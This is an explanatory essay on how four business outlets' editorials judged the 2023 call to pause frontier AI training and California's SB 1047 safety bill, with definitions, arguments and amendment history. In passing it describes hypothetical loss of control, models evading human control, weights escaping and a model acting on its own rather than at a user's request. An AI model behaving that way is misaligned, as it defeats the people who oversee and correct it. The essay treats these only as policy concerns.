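# How the business press has judged AI pauses, licensing and safety laws

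## Who speaks for each paper, and how to read an editorial

An editorial is an unsigned article that states its publication's opinion. Since 2023, The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, The Economist and Bloomberg Opinion have judged several proposals for restraining artificial intelligence in their editorials. Some would pause the development of the most capable systems. Others would require companies to get a government licence before building or releasing such systems, or to test their products and disclose the results.

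*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) traces the rush of proposals to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which drew enormous investment from technology companies and alerted officials to possible harms, from disinformation to help with biological weapons. Editors at business papers had to weigh both for readers who stood to gain from the investment and might bear much of the cost of any restraint. Their verdicts are mixed, even though three of the four outlets explicitly profess free markets or free trade. To compare these verdicts, readers need to know whose opinion each article expresses.

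### How editors reach a position

The Boston Globe's *What is an Editorial* describes a common American routine, though the Globe is not one of the four papers covered here. Its board has eight members, each with a field of expertise. They meet daily, do their own research and often consult policymakers, advocates or academics before deciding on a position. No individual signs the editorial because it gives the official view of the paper as an institution, and the publisher can veto it.

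At The Wall Street Journal, separate departments write editorials and report the news. In January 2022, the paper's *About Us* page put the newsroom under an editor in chief and the opinion pages under an editorial page editor, Paul Gigot; the two reported separately to the chief executive of Dow Jones, which publishes the paper. Editorials express the views of the editorial board, as PolitiFact's *Wall Street Journal editorial page* notes, and do not bind the reporters, some of whom have circulated letters of protest about the opinion section. Bradley Hope, a former investigative reporter at the paper, told Columbia Journalism Review that the team that questions every word of news copy does not review op-eds, the signed opinion articles. A Journal news story about an AI bill is therefore not evidence of the board's view of the bill.

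The Economist needs more care, because almost nothing in it carries a byline, so a missing byline doesn't identify an editorial as it does in other papers. The paper takes its official positions in leaders, its word for editorials. Explaining its lack of bylines on its website in October 2021, The Economist said that staff debate the leaders each week in meetings open to the whole editorial department, and that shared drafting and heavy editing make many articles the work of a "hive mind". It also said that its news coverage would incorporate the paper's perspective. An article in the business section may therefore lean visibly for or against an AI law, but a leader gives the paper's considered verdict. Guest essays and special reports, which are long collections on one topic, do carry bylines.

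Bloomberg began publishing editorials in 2011, when it opened its opinion section under the name Bloomberg View. The first one defended the decision to publish them. Poynter's *Why Bloomberg View is publishing old-fashioned editorials* quotes its argument that an unsigned article "seems old-fashioned", but that editorials can be "logically consistent with one another" in a way that a page of competing columnists cannot. If a board claims consistency, readers can fairly expect its verdict on one AI policy to fit its verdict on the next. Bloomberg now credits its editorials to "The Editors", and the syndicated text of Bloomberg Opinion's 2026 editorial *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* ends with a note that the board publishes the views of the editors. The Financial Times credits its editorials to "The Editorial Board".

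A signed column represents only the columnist's view, even when the columnist also writes unsigned editorials. An older biography, Open to Debate's *Clive Crook*, says Crook wrote both at Bloomberg, after working as deputy editor of The Economist, where he guided the editorial line, and as a Washington commentator for the Financial Times. Guest essays and letters also represent only their writers' views. On AI, those writers may be company executives or legislators defending a bill, and editors can print a piece without agreeing with it.

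### What the papers profess, who owns them and who reads them

*Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2024), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, reproduces the Journal board's creed from the board's web page. The creed begins "We speak for free markets and free people" and invokes two documents of 1776, the Declaration of Independence and Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*. The board supports free trade and sound money, opposes confiscatory taxation, and sides with the individual against "dictators, bullies and even the tempers of momentary majorities". An editor who takes that last phrase seriously will give little weight to a poll showing that most people want AI slowed down.

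James Wilson founded The Economist in 1843, and the paper opposed Britain's corn laws, which kept grain expensive by limiting imports. It calls itself liberal in the nineteenth-century sense and holds that a state needs "an excellent reason" to take money or power away from its citizens. That standard is high but can be met, and a credible risk of mass death might qualify. The Journal's creed contains no such exception. Bloomberg's first editorial pledged the board "to nonpartisanship and intellectual honesty, to free markets and data-driven solutions". The commitment to data is hard to apply to AI, because the gravest harms under discussion have not happened.

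The motto of the Financial Times, "Without fear and without favour", promises independence but does not commit the editors to any economic doctrine. Their editorials are a better guide to their preferences. In a single week of November 2025, the Financial Times board asked the British chancellor for credible savings, "calibrated tax rises" and a signal in favour of growth, complained of "clumsy compromises" at a climate summit, and warned that a legal ban on paying ransoms to cyber attackers could have unintended consequences. Judging by this small sample, the board wants growth and does not object to government action as such, but worries about how a ban will work out.

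These statements of principle suggest a presumption against restraint, strongest at the Journal. They leave open what would overturn that presumption, and they don't settle any question about AI.

The Economist limits its shareholders' power. Its articles of association bar any shareholder from owning more than half the company or casting more than 20% of the votes, and independent trustees must approve the choice of editor. Tani (2026), in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, reports that investors have little control over the paper. In October 2021 the largest shareholder was Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company, with 43.4% of the shares. The Rothschild family has since sold its 26.9% to the Canadian businessman Stephen Smith. Slaughter and May, the buyer's law firm, dates the deal to 23 April 2026. The private Japanese company Nikkei owns all of the Financial Times, and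 Bloomberg Opinion belongs to Bloomberg L.P., the financial-data company that Michael Bloomberg founded.

News Corp, the Journal's ultimate parent, has a commercial interest in AI companies. Its chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in its August 2026 results that the group had content agreements with OpenAI and Meta, was in advanced talks with several other companies, and was pursuing those that used its work without paying. The Economist's board of directors in October 2021 included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Neither fact shows that anyone pressured an editorial writer. The commercial interests are also mixed, since a publisher can both supply an AI company and oppose it in court.

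The Journal has by far the most paying readers of the three outlets with published counts. TheWrap's *News Corp Beats Q4 Revenue, Earnings Estimates* gives it 4.8 million subscriptions for the quarter to June 2026, nearly 4.5 million of them digital only. The Financial Times claimed 1.9 million paying readers by September 2026, up from 1.62 million in 2025, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025*. The Economist had 1.36 million paid subscribers in November 2026, including corporate subscriptions but not newsstand sales, according to Fischer (2026) in *The Economist credits video for subscription, revenue surge*. Tani reports that its median subscriber is 61. Tribune Content Agency distributes Bloomberg's editorials to other outlets, so they can reach readers who don't subscribe to Bloomberg.

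The Cato Institute's 2018 book review *Free People, Free Markets* called the Journal's editorial page the most widely read in the United States and "probably the most influential". Cato is a libertarian think tank, so the review is a friendly one.

### The policies under judgement

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Anderljung and Korinek, who helped introduce the term in a July 2023 white paper, add the condition that such a model could have capabilities that severely threaten public safety, such as helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or evading human control. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so several have used the amount of computing power that goes into training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while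 the European Union's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25. Anderljung and Korinek call computing power only a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. An editorial writer who complains that a law will catch the wrong models is criticising this indirect way of measuring risk.

A pause is a halt or deliberate slowing of frontier model development, whether companies choose it or a government imposes it. Licensing requires a developer or a model to have official permission before training or release. Release approval is narrower, since officials vet or restrict one finished model before the public gets it. Aviation has similar versions of both, because regulators approve a new aircraft before it flies and separately decide who may fly it.

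A safety bill is a proposed law that puts testing, disclosure or liability duties on frontier developers to prevent severe harm. It usually lets a company release a model without asking first. Anderljung and Korinek would instead put the burden of proof on the makers of the riskiest systems, who would have to present a regulator with a "safety case" showing that the risks are acceptable. They reject making the regulator prove a model unsafe before it can be stopped, because the companies have far more expertise than the state. Someone who trusts companies more than officials, or who doubts that anyone can prove a negative about a new technology, will object most to this part of the scheme.

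Preemption is the overriding of state laws by a federal law or order on the same subject. It accounts for a trap in the vocabulary. "Moratorium" can mean a halt to AI development, in which case it is another word for a pause. It can also mean a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws for some years, which halts the regulation and lets the development run on. People who want a moratorium of the one kind tend to oppose the other, so a headline with the word in it needs a second look. ("Licensing" has decoys of its own: in Bloomberg's editorial on AI taxes it refers to the permits that workers need to practise a trade.)

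Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI will cause mass casualties or worse, either because people misuse it or through loss of control, when nobody can correct or stop the system any longer. In November 2023, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI.

### Four questions to put to an editorial

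1. Which harm do the editors name? Lost jobs, faked videos and an engineered pandemic call for different remedies. A board that has written only about jobs has not yet answered the case for a pause, which rests mostly on catastrophe.
2. Would they accept a cost to prevent that harm? It is cheap to grant that a risk is real. The telling sentence is one that gives something up, such as a faster release, a lower bill for compliance or some part of a lead over China.
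3. Which policy do they back? Opposition to one bill is compatible with wanting a stronger bill, a federal bill or no bill at all, and editorials are often clearer about what they reject.
4. Which argument decides the verdict? A useful test is to strike the argument out and see whether the conclusion still stands.

The test in the last question matters because boards can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and those reasons determine which alternatives they would accept. One editor may oppose licensing for fear of regulatory capture, meaning rules that the regulated firms have shaped to keep out rivals, but might accept a licence with protections for small companies. Anderljung and Korinek concede that heavy regulatory duties could concentrate the market, and propose subsidies and antitrust enforcement to protect such companies. An editor who makes the competitiveness argument,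 that restraint at home is futile while rivals abroad carry on, would want a treaty. An editor who thinks the danger is imaginary would reject both the licence and the treaty.

Bloomberg Opinion answers each of the questions in its editorial on AI taxes. It identifies job displacement as the harm, and it is willing to spend public money to help displaced workers but not to slow adoption. Its main argument is about lost productivity.

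### Limits of the evidence

All four outlets charge for access, which skews what non-subscribers can learn about them. Bloomberg's syndicated editorials often appear in full on other sites, so its reasoning is easier to follow. For many Financial Times editorials, non-subscribers can see only the headline and a one-line summary, which may convey the verdict but seldom the argument. For example, an editorial in the November 2025 batch is headlined "Should we ban ransom payments to cyber attackers?", and its summary, about unintended consequences, suggests that the paper opposes a ban but doesn't state this outright.

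Other editorials can be found only in newsletters that excerpt them or in replies from the people they criticised. A reply is good evidence that the editorial exists but weaker evidence of what it argued, since an offended legislator will quote the sentence that upset them and may leave out the one that supported the conclusion.

A paper may have commented on a bill even if a search finds no editorial about it. The board could have discussed the bill in two paragraphs of an article about something else, under a headline that mentions neither the bill nor AI. This also makes counts of editorials for and against a policy unreliable.

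## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for the pause in an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It calls for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories cannot arrange the pause quickly.

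The pause would have applied only to training new models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, says that products already on the market could stay there and that most AI research could continue, since very few companies could train anything beyond GPT-4. During the pause, those companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, enforced by outside auditors and strict enough to make any complying system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

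The letter also asked governments to set up regulators dedicated to AI, track the most capable systems and large pools of computing power, require watermarks on synthetic material, build a system of audits and certification, establish liability for harm, fund safety research and create institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption. It therefore combined a six-month pause with permanent oversight, and much of the argument that followed was about which of the two editors took to be the real proposal.

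By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell had advised on the text, but the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, and some later hedged their support. A few DeepMind researchers signed. According to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk and other tech experts call for ‘pause’ on advanced AI* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times news story, none of the first 1,000 signatories identified themselves as OpenAI employees.

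### Bloomberg: a harmless pause and a disastrous sequel

Bloomberg's editors replied within about two weeks with *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023). Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), a post on a technology-policy blog critical of pre-emptive regulation, credited the article at the time to the Bloomberg Opinion editors. It also reads like an editorial, although a reprint carries the byline "Bloomberg News", which would suggest the newsroom wrote it.

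The editorial's argument is milder than its headline. The editors called many of the signatories thoughtful and said their concerns deserved to be taken seriously. They doubted that anyone could enforce a worldwide pause, and added that even an enforced one probably wouldn't do much to halt progress in six months. If a brief and partial moratorium made people think harder about safety, they wrote, "it's hard to see much harm". The disaster in the headline is what they expected to come after the pause, "a more generalized opposition to progress".

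As evidence that this would follow, the editors quoted the letter's calls for new regulators, auditors and well-funded institutions, and its statement that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. They called this "a formula for outright stagnation", arguing that no one can be fully confident that a technology will have only positive effects. The letter's standard is less strict than that. It does not use the words "fully" or "only positive", and the confidence it requires rises with the size of a system's potential effects, so a chatbot for booking restaurants would need much less than a system that could design a virus. The letter's phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which the editors did not quote, would have been a better target for their criticism.

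Next they turned to what a slowdown would cost. The United States leads in digital technology, they argued, partly because it did not constrain the industry in advance with "well-meaning but dubious regulation". They said AI promised advances in medicine, climate science, education and manufacturing, and might be contributing more than $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. That figure supports their case less than it seems to, because it estimates the value of all AI, including the systems that the letter would have left alone. A six-month pause on the largest models would delay some of those gains by half a year. The full sum is at stake only if the pause never ends, so this argument too depends on what would happen after the six months.

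The editors also denied the signatories' claim that the industry was in an "out-of-control race". They argued that companies already answer to liability law, consumer protection and public opinion, and have "every incentive" to make their products safe. The Technology Liberation Front post makes the same case at greater length, adding civil-rights law and agencies' power to recall defective products. The argument is a fair reply to concerns about biased hiring software or a chatbot that libels people, but a weak one on catastrophe, because a company can't pay damages larger than its assets and a court can only act once there is a harm to sue over. The editors mentioned the letter's warning about "loss of control of our civilization" in their second paragraph but never came back to it.

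Instead of a pause, Bloomberg Opinion wanted governments to fund research into AI risks and publish best practices. It cited the voluntary risk-management framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology as a model. It also wanted lawmakers to require companies to be transparent, protect consumers and watch for new threats. The Future of Life Institute had supported the same framework, and its letter calling for the pause also asked for public money for safety research. The two sides agreed on much of the programme but disagreed about whether the largest training runs should wait for it.

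### The Economist: mundane harms first

The Economist published its leader, *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence*, later in April 2023. The leader opened with the letter's questions about jobs, non-human minds and loss of control, then rejected a pause as an overreaction and unenforceable. The Economist still wanted considerably more regulation than Bloomberg did.

The editors ranked the dangers by the evidence for each. They put bias, loss of privacy and disputes over intellectual property first, since existing systems already raised these problems, and extinction far behind. They described how an advanced system might cause harm on a massive scale, by making poisons or viruses or by persuading people to commit terrorism, and said readers should not dismiss such scenarios. But they thought all of them involved a great deal of guesswork and a leap from the technology of the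 day. Many also depended on a rogue system having unlimited energy, money and computing power, which people could withhold.

Unlike Bloomberg's editorial, the leader addressed the experts' own estimates of the risk. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, a quarter put the chance at zero, and the median answer was 5%. The leader discounted these figures, arguing that experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field compared with other forecasters. It also said that Musk, who was starting an AI company, stood to gain if his rivals stopped work.

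The remark about Musk is fair but has no bearing on Bengio or Russell. The leader's discounting of the experts' estimate matters more. No regulator would certify an airliner with a 5% chance of crashing, so an editor who accepted the median estimate could hardly have called a six-month pause an overreaction. The verdict depends on the true figure being far lower than 5%, and the leader gave a reason to lower the estimate without saying by how much. Experts might also be more worried than other forecasters because they know more.

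The Economist compared the approaches governments were already taking to regulating AI. Britain had just published a white paper that told existing regulators to cover AI but, according to The Irish Times reprint, gave them no new powers or funding. The Economist thought this light touch was unlikely to be enough. It argued that if AI mattered as much as cars, planes and medicines, it would need new rules, as they had. It thought the European Union's draft law came closest to the right approach, because the law sorted uses of AI by risk and required more monitoring and disclosure as the risk rose. But it found the law's categories too elaborate and would have preferred broad principles.

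The editors' own plan came in stages. Companies would first have to disclose how they trained, ran and monitored their systems, and submit to inspections. Governments could tighten the rules later and perhaps add a dedicated regulator. If plausible evidence of a threat to human existence emerged, treaties like those on nuclear weapons might follow. In the meantime, an international research body modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, could watch for that evidence. The plan fitted the paper's professed creed, and readers could hold the paper to it because the editors had named a kind of evidence that would change their minds. But they did not say what that evidence would look like, so readers might disagree over whether an evaluator's report that a model had helped to design a pathogen was plausible evidence or more guesswork.

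### The Journal and the Financial Times

Searches turn up no editorial from that spring in which The Wall Street Journal's board took a position on the letter. The board's principles suggest that it would have opposed it, but this is only an inference.

In *A Six-Month AI Pause*, a signed column in the Journal, Peggy Noonan argued that six months was too short, a surprising position for a free-market opinion page. She cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

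The nearest thing to a Financial Times verdict is *AI needs superintelligent regulation*, an article from May 2023. AllSides (2023), a site that collects news and opinion from across the political spectrum, listed it as opinion on 17 May, and Today in the Markets reposted it in full, without a byline or the paper's name. The article is written in the institutional voice of an editorial and probably is one, but the attribution is less secure than for the Bloomberg and Economist pieces.

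Only two sentences of the Financial Times article deal with the pause. After noting that several leading researchers wanted a moratorium, the article says that "pauses are pointless unless clearer governance regimes can be put in place". This sets a condition for a pause rather than rejecting the idea outright. The institute could have accepted that condition, since it wanted the pause to produce safety protocols and new regulators. Bloomberg's editors, by contrast, feared that a pause would lead to more regulation.

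The article favours heavier regulation than Bloomberg does. Companies should agree on common principles, such as never passing off a chatbot as a human, existing regulators should adapt their rules, and public agencies should build up enough expertise to resist capture by the industry. Officials would approve algorithms in advance in a few life-and-death fields such as healthcare and the military. For consumer products such as self-driving cars, the article proposes "governance by accident", as in aviation, where authorities order changes from every manufacturer once a fault comes to light. That method has made flying much safer, but it depends on the industry and its regulator surviving each accident to learn from it, and the signatories were worried about AI accidents that they might not survive.

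A more impatient signed column in the Financial Times, published in early April and reprinted by The Irish Times (2023), compared governments' efforts to "waving a small red flag at an accelerating train". It called for independent institutions that could audit companies' algorithms and restrict their use. The Irish Times (2023), a general daily rather than a business paper, had already run an editorial on the future of AI headlined "time to pause". None of the four business outlets is known to have run an editorial that agreed with it.

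### Checking a pause, and ending it

Three objections recur in these articles and in the wider debate: nobody could verify a pause, nobody had said what would end it, and rivals would use it to catch up. The letter and the institute's later answers address some of these objections better than others.

The institute had no system for verifying a pause. Its staff proposed in the FAQs that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold of computing power, but applying that threshold would require knowing who was running what on which chips. The letter asked policymakers to build that sort of tracking during the pause, so at the start outsiders would have had little beyond the companies' word that they were complying.

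Enforcing a pause within one country would be easier than it sounds. Only a handful of companies could train the models in question, each had many employees who would notice a secret run, and a government could demand reports, as President Biden's executive order later did, and punish false ones. Enforcing a pause between hostile states would be much harder. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze when it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would stop while American firms held a lead. The Economist's "unenforceable" was about right for the worldwide pause that the signatories wanted, but too sweeping for a national one.

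Some opponents worried instead about the power needed to enforce a pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a global halt would need institutions so powerful that they would raise the risk of a permanent world tyranny. This worry hardly applies to the six-month pause proposed in the letter, which asked companies to stop voluntarily and governments to step in only if they did not. It applies more to the indefinite, worldwide ban that some campaigners have wanted since.

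A more damaging criticism concerned how a pause would end. Bloomberg columnist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, asked what kind of proof would allow progress to resume. The letter sets a minimum of six months and no maximum. It names the criminal-law standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" but does not specify who would decide whether it had been met. A footnote supports this standard by citing a much weaker one, an international principle that AI systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk". Most cars on the road meet the weaker standard, but it is doubtful that any large language model could have met the stricter one in 2023, or that anyone would have known how to test for it.

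The letter listed examples of technologies that society had paused in a footnote: human cloning, the editing of inheritable human genes, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics. Bans on human cloning have no end date, and hardly anyone wants eugenics to resume, so an editor who suspected that the six-month pause would become permanent could have cited these examples.

The institute's staff chose a better example in their FAQs. In the 1970s, biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on safety rules. They then resumed the experiments, and the field flourished. But the biologists could sort their experiments by hazard and match each class to a level of physical containment. The AI laboratories of 2023 had no comparable way to tell a dangerous training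 run from a safe one before finishing it, and six months would have been a short time to develop one.

The institute answered concerns about rivals by saying that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. The first claim is plausible for a six-month pause, but the same FAQs conceded that the governance measures the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long enough to finish those measures would give competitors more time to catch up. Bloomberg's editors, who thought the proposed halt trivial and its likely extension ruinous, had identified this problem, even if they overstated the harm an extension would do.

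The underlying disagreement was over who had the burden of proof. The signatories wanted developers to show that a powerful system was safe before building it. Bloomberg Opinion wanted entrepreneurs to carry on while safety work proceeded in parallel. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* explicitly argues for the second view: since societies don't pause most new technologies, those who want an exception must make the case for it. That precedent works well for products such as toasters and mobile phones. How far it applies to AI depends on whether there would be time to correct the mistake after a first serious failure. The editorials contained little on that question beyond The Economist's remark about guesswork.

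A paper that opposed the letter did not necessarily dismiss the danger, since someone can fear a catastrophe and still oppose a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate among people who all believed that AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would make matters better or worse.

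### What became of the pause

No leading laboratory announced a pause. In June 2023 Musk said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). The next month he launched his own AI company, xAI, much as The Economist had led its readers to expect. By October, after the six months had run out, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, was still warning of a "race to the bottom" in a Guardian interview excerpted by Slashdot (*Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom,' Says MIT*).

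The generalised opposition to progress that Bloomberg's editors feared did not arrive either, at least not soon. In August 2024 The Economist looked back at the letter in another leader, *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good*. It wrote that "the mood has changed". People who had worried that AI was moving too fast now worried that it might be less useful than expected and that technology firms had overhyped it. Regulators had moved from "vague, hypothetical risks to specific and immediate ones", such as racial bias in lending software, deepfakes and the use of copyrighted work in training.

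The editors welcomed the shift, which matched their ranking of the dangers sixteen months earlier, but they now saw less urgency in regulating the largest danger. In 2023 they had wanted governments to start laying foundations at once, so that stricter rules could follow if the evidence called for them. In 2024 they accepted that specific safety regulations might be needed "in time", but argued that existential risk was too hard to quantify to legislate against yet. The signatories, who had faced much the same uncertainty, had concluded that the laboratories should stop until they knew more. The mood changed again in 2026, when AI companies themselves asked for a slowdown.

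## State safety bills, from California's SB 1047 to the laws of 2025

In August 2024, The Economist praised regulators for turning from hypothetical risks to immediate ones. That month, California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic AI risks, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose account comes from the bill's supporters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He had remarked that the bill "had created its own weather system", according to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM.

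Most of what editors had written against the pause did not apply to SB 1047, because the bill did not require anyone to stop training models. Editors could still object to its aim of preventing disasters that had not happened, to its method, or to a state taking on the task at all. Much of the public argument was about provisions the bill did not contain, so knowing what was in it helps readers tell which objection an editor is making.

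### How SB 1047 would have worked

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further, would have taken on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could have changed only with inflation.

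If a training run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million and the price of computing halves, the same run costs $50 million. A developer could then do twice as much training before the law applied. SB 1047's dollar threshold would have permanently exempted small firms, but as prices fell it would also have exempted models as powerful as the ones that worried legislators in 2024.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill also covered a limited form of loss of control, in which a model acting with little human oversight caused harm on that scale by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms "of comparable severity" counted too. The bill excluded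 harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the state's attorney general the full text on request.

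Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The developer made this judgement itself and did not need official approval, so the bill was not a licensing scheme.

Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. A senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make it work) or a model acting on its own instead of at a user's request. Cloud-computing companies would have had to identify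 customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

The attorney general would have enforced these requirements in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the threshold, that means at most $10 million and then $30 million, which a company that could afford the training run could also afford. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders to stop, which were greater threats than the fines.

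### The amendments of August 2024

Much of this was softer than in earlier drafts. Wiener amended the bill in mid-August, and *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of a group that supported the bill, sets out the changes. The amended bill limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Executives no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing state agency, with a nine-member board to oversee them. They also made the $10 million floor for fine-tuning permanent.

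The legal standard also changed from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm to "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law. Developers would have to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take, and they could meet that standard and still be wrong about a model. This made the bill much less like the 2023 letter, which demanded safety "beyond a reasonable doubt". An editor who disliked the letter for asking companies to prove a negative had less reason to dislike the bill.

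Some supporters thought Wiener had given away too much. Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, quoted the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This summary overstated the change. The final text dropped the power to fine a company for careless conduct that had not yet endangered anyone, but it still allowed fines for an imminent threat and let the attorney general seek a court order over any violation.

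After the amendments, Anthropic moved to measured support for a bill that would have regulated it. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports that legislators had adopted some of the company's suggestions, and that Anthropic thought serious misuse might be possible in "as little as 1-3 years". Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development.

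The requirement to build a shutdown switch, which covered only models under the developer's control, drew some of the heaviest criticism. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly building an AI start-up, warned that it would "shackle open-source development", because nobody would build on a model that its maker might turn off. Analysts for the California Assembly wrote that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch", and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) listed the switch among several provisions that opponents had misdescribed.

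Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had a better complaint about the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The ban also covered modified copies, so a company that wanted to publish its weights would have had to judge beforehand how strangers might modify them, knowing it could not recall them afterwards. That would probably have discouraged some companies from publishing. Whether this was a defect depends on how dangerous the published models would have been.

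### The veto and the Financial Times editorial

Newsom gave two main reasons for his veto. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

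Astral Codex Ten mocked the first reason, since the bill's opponents had been demanding guarantees that it would exempt small models. The two reasons also seem to conflict, since the first implies a broader law and the second a narrower one. They are consistent only if Newsom wanted to regulate models by their use, regardless of size. The law would then set strict rules for a small model that controls a dam and none for a huge one that drafts routine emails.

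The Financial Times' editorial board responded to the veto within eleven days. Non-subscribers encountered its argument mainly through two replies that quote it, one from each side of the dispute. The board wrote that it would be better if safety rules were "hashed out and enacted at ...", and that lawmakers should meanwhile "rework and clarify vague rules". *California Legislators Are Not Equipped to Rework Their AI Law* (Omaar, 2024) says the board also thought getting AI regulation right was worth the effort.

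The board seems to have accepted the bill's aim. It objected to the method, chiefly because it was vague, and preferred that a different level of government handle the issue. Since the board advised lawmakers to rework the bill, it presumably wanted some version to pass. Its position was therefore much friendlier to the bill than an endorsement of the veto by someone who thought catastrophic risk was imaginary.

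The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024) agreed that federal rules would be better, but said that Congress was "bogged down in election-year politicking" and that states should not wait. It also argued against limiting regulation to "high-risk environments", on the grounds that advanced AI was a general-purpose tool and a model built to translate documents could end up controlling a power grid. The phrase "high-risk environments" comes from Newsom's veto message. The Center treated it as part of the board's argument, but the letter does not make clear whether the board endorsed the idea or only reported it. The board may well have been sympathetic, since the May 2023 article, probably a Financial Times editorial, had wanted officials to approve algorithms in advance only in a few life-and-death fields.

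### Who had the better of the exchange

The Center was right about timing. The first American laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models came from the states, in 2025, and a state that had waited for Congress would have had no such law. If Anthropic's estimate of one to three years was roughly correct, even a delay of one legislative session would have been a serious setback.

This does not refute the board, which in the quotations says only where rules would be best made, not that states should do nothing until then. Wiener largely agreed with the board. Kohler reports that Wiener would have welcomed a strong federal law that overrode his own, and his bill already gave way to any federal law that preempted it. Any disagreement was therefore about what states should do without a federal law.

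The Center's letter did not answer some other arguments for federal rules. OpenAI maintained that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and therefore a federal responsibility. Other opponents, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), expected a tangle of overlapping state rules. The national-security argument has some force, because a state attorney general has no access to classified intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon. But SB 1047 mostly asked companies to test their own products and record the results, which they could do without a security clearance.

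The Center was also right that a general-purpose model cannot be confined to one setting, but it picked a poor example. A grid operator that installs a translation model in its control room is using it in a high-risk environment, so a law about such environments would apply to the operator. In a better example from Astral Codex Ten, Meta publishes a model and a terrorist group fine-tunes it to help with an attack. A rule about uses would put the duty on the terrorists, who would be unlikely to comply. Such a rule would also be ineffective if a model caused harm that nobody had asked for, since nobody would have chosen that use.

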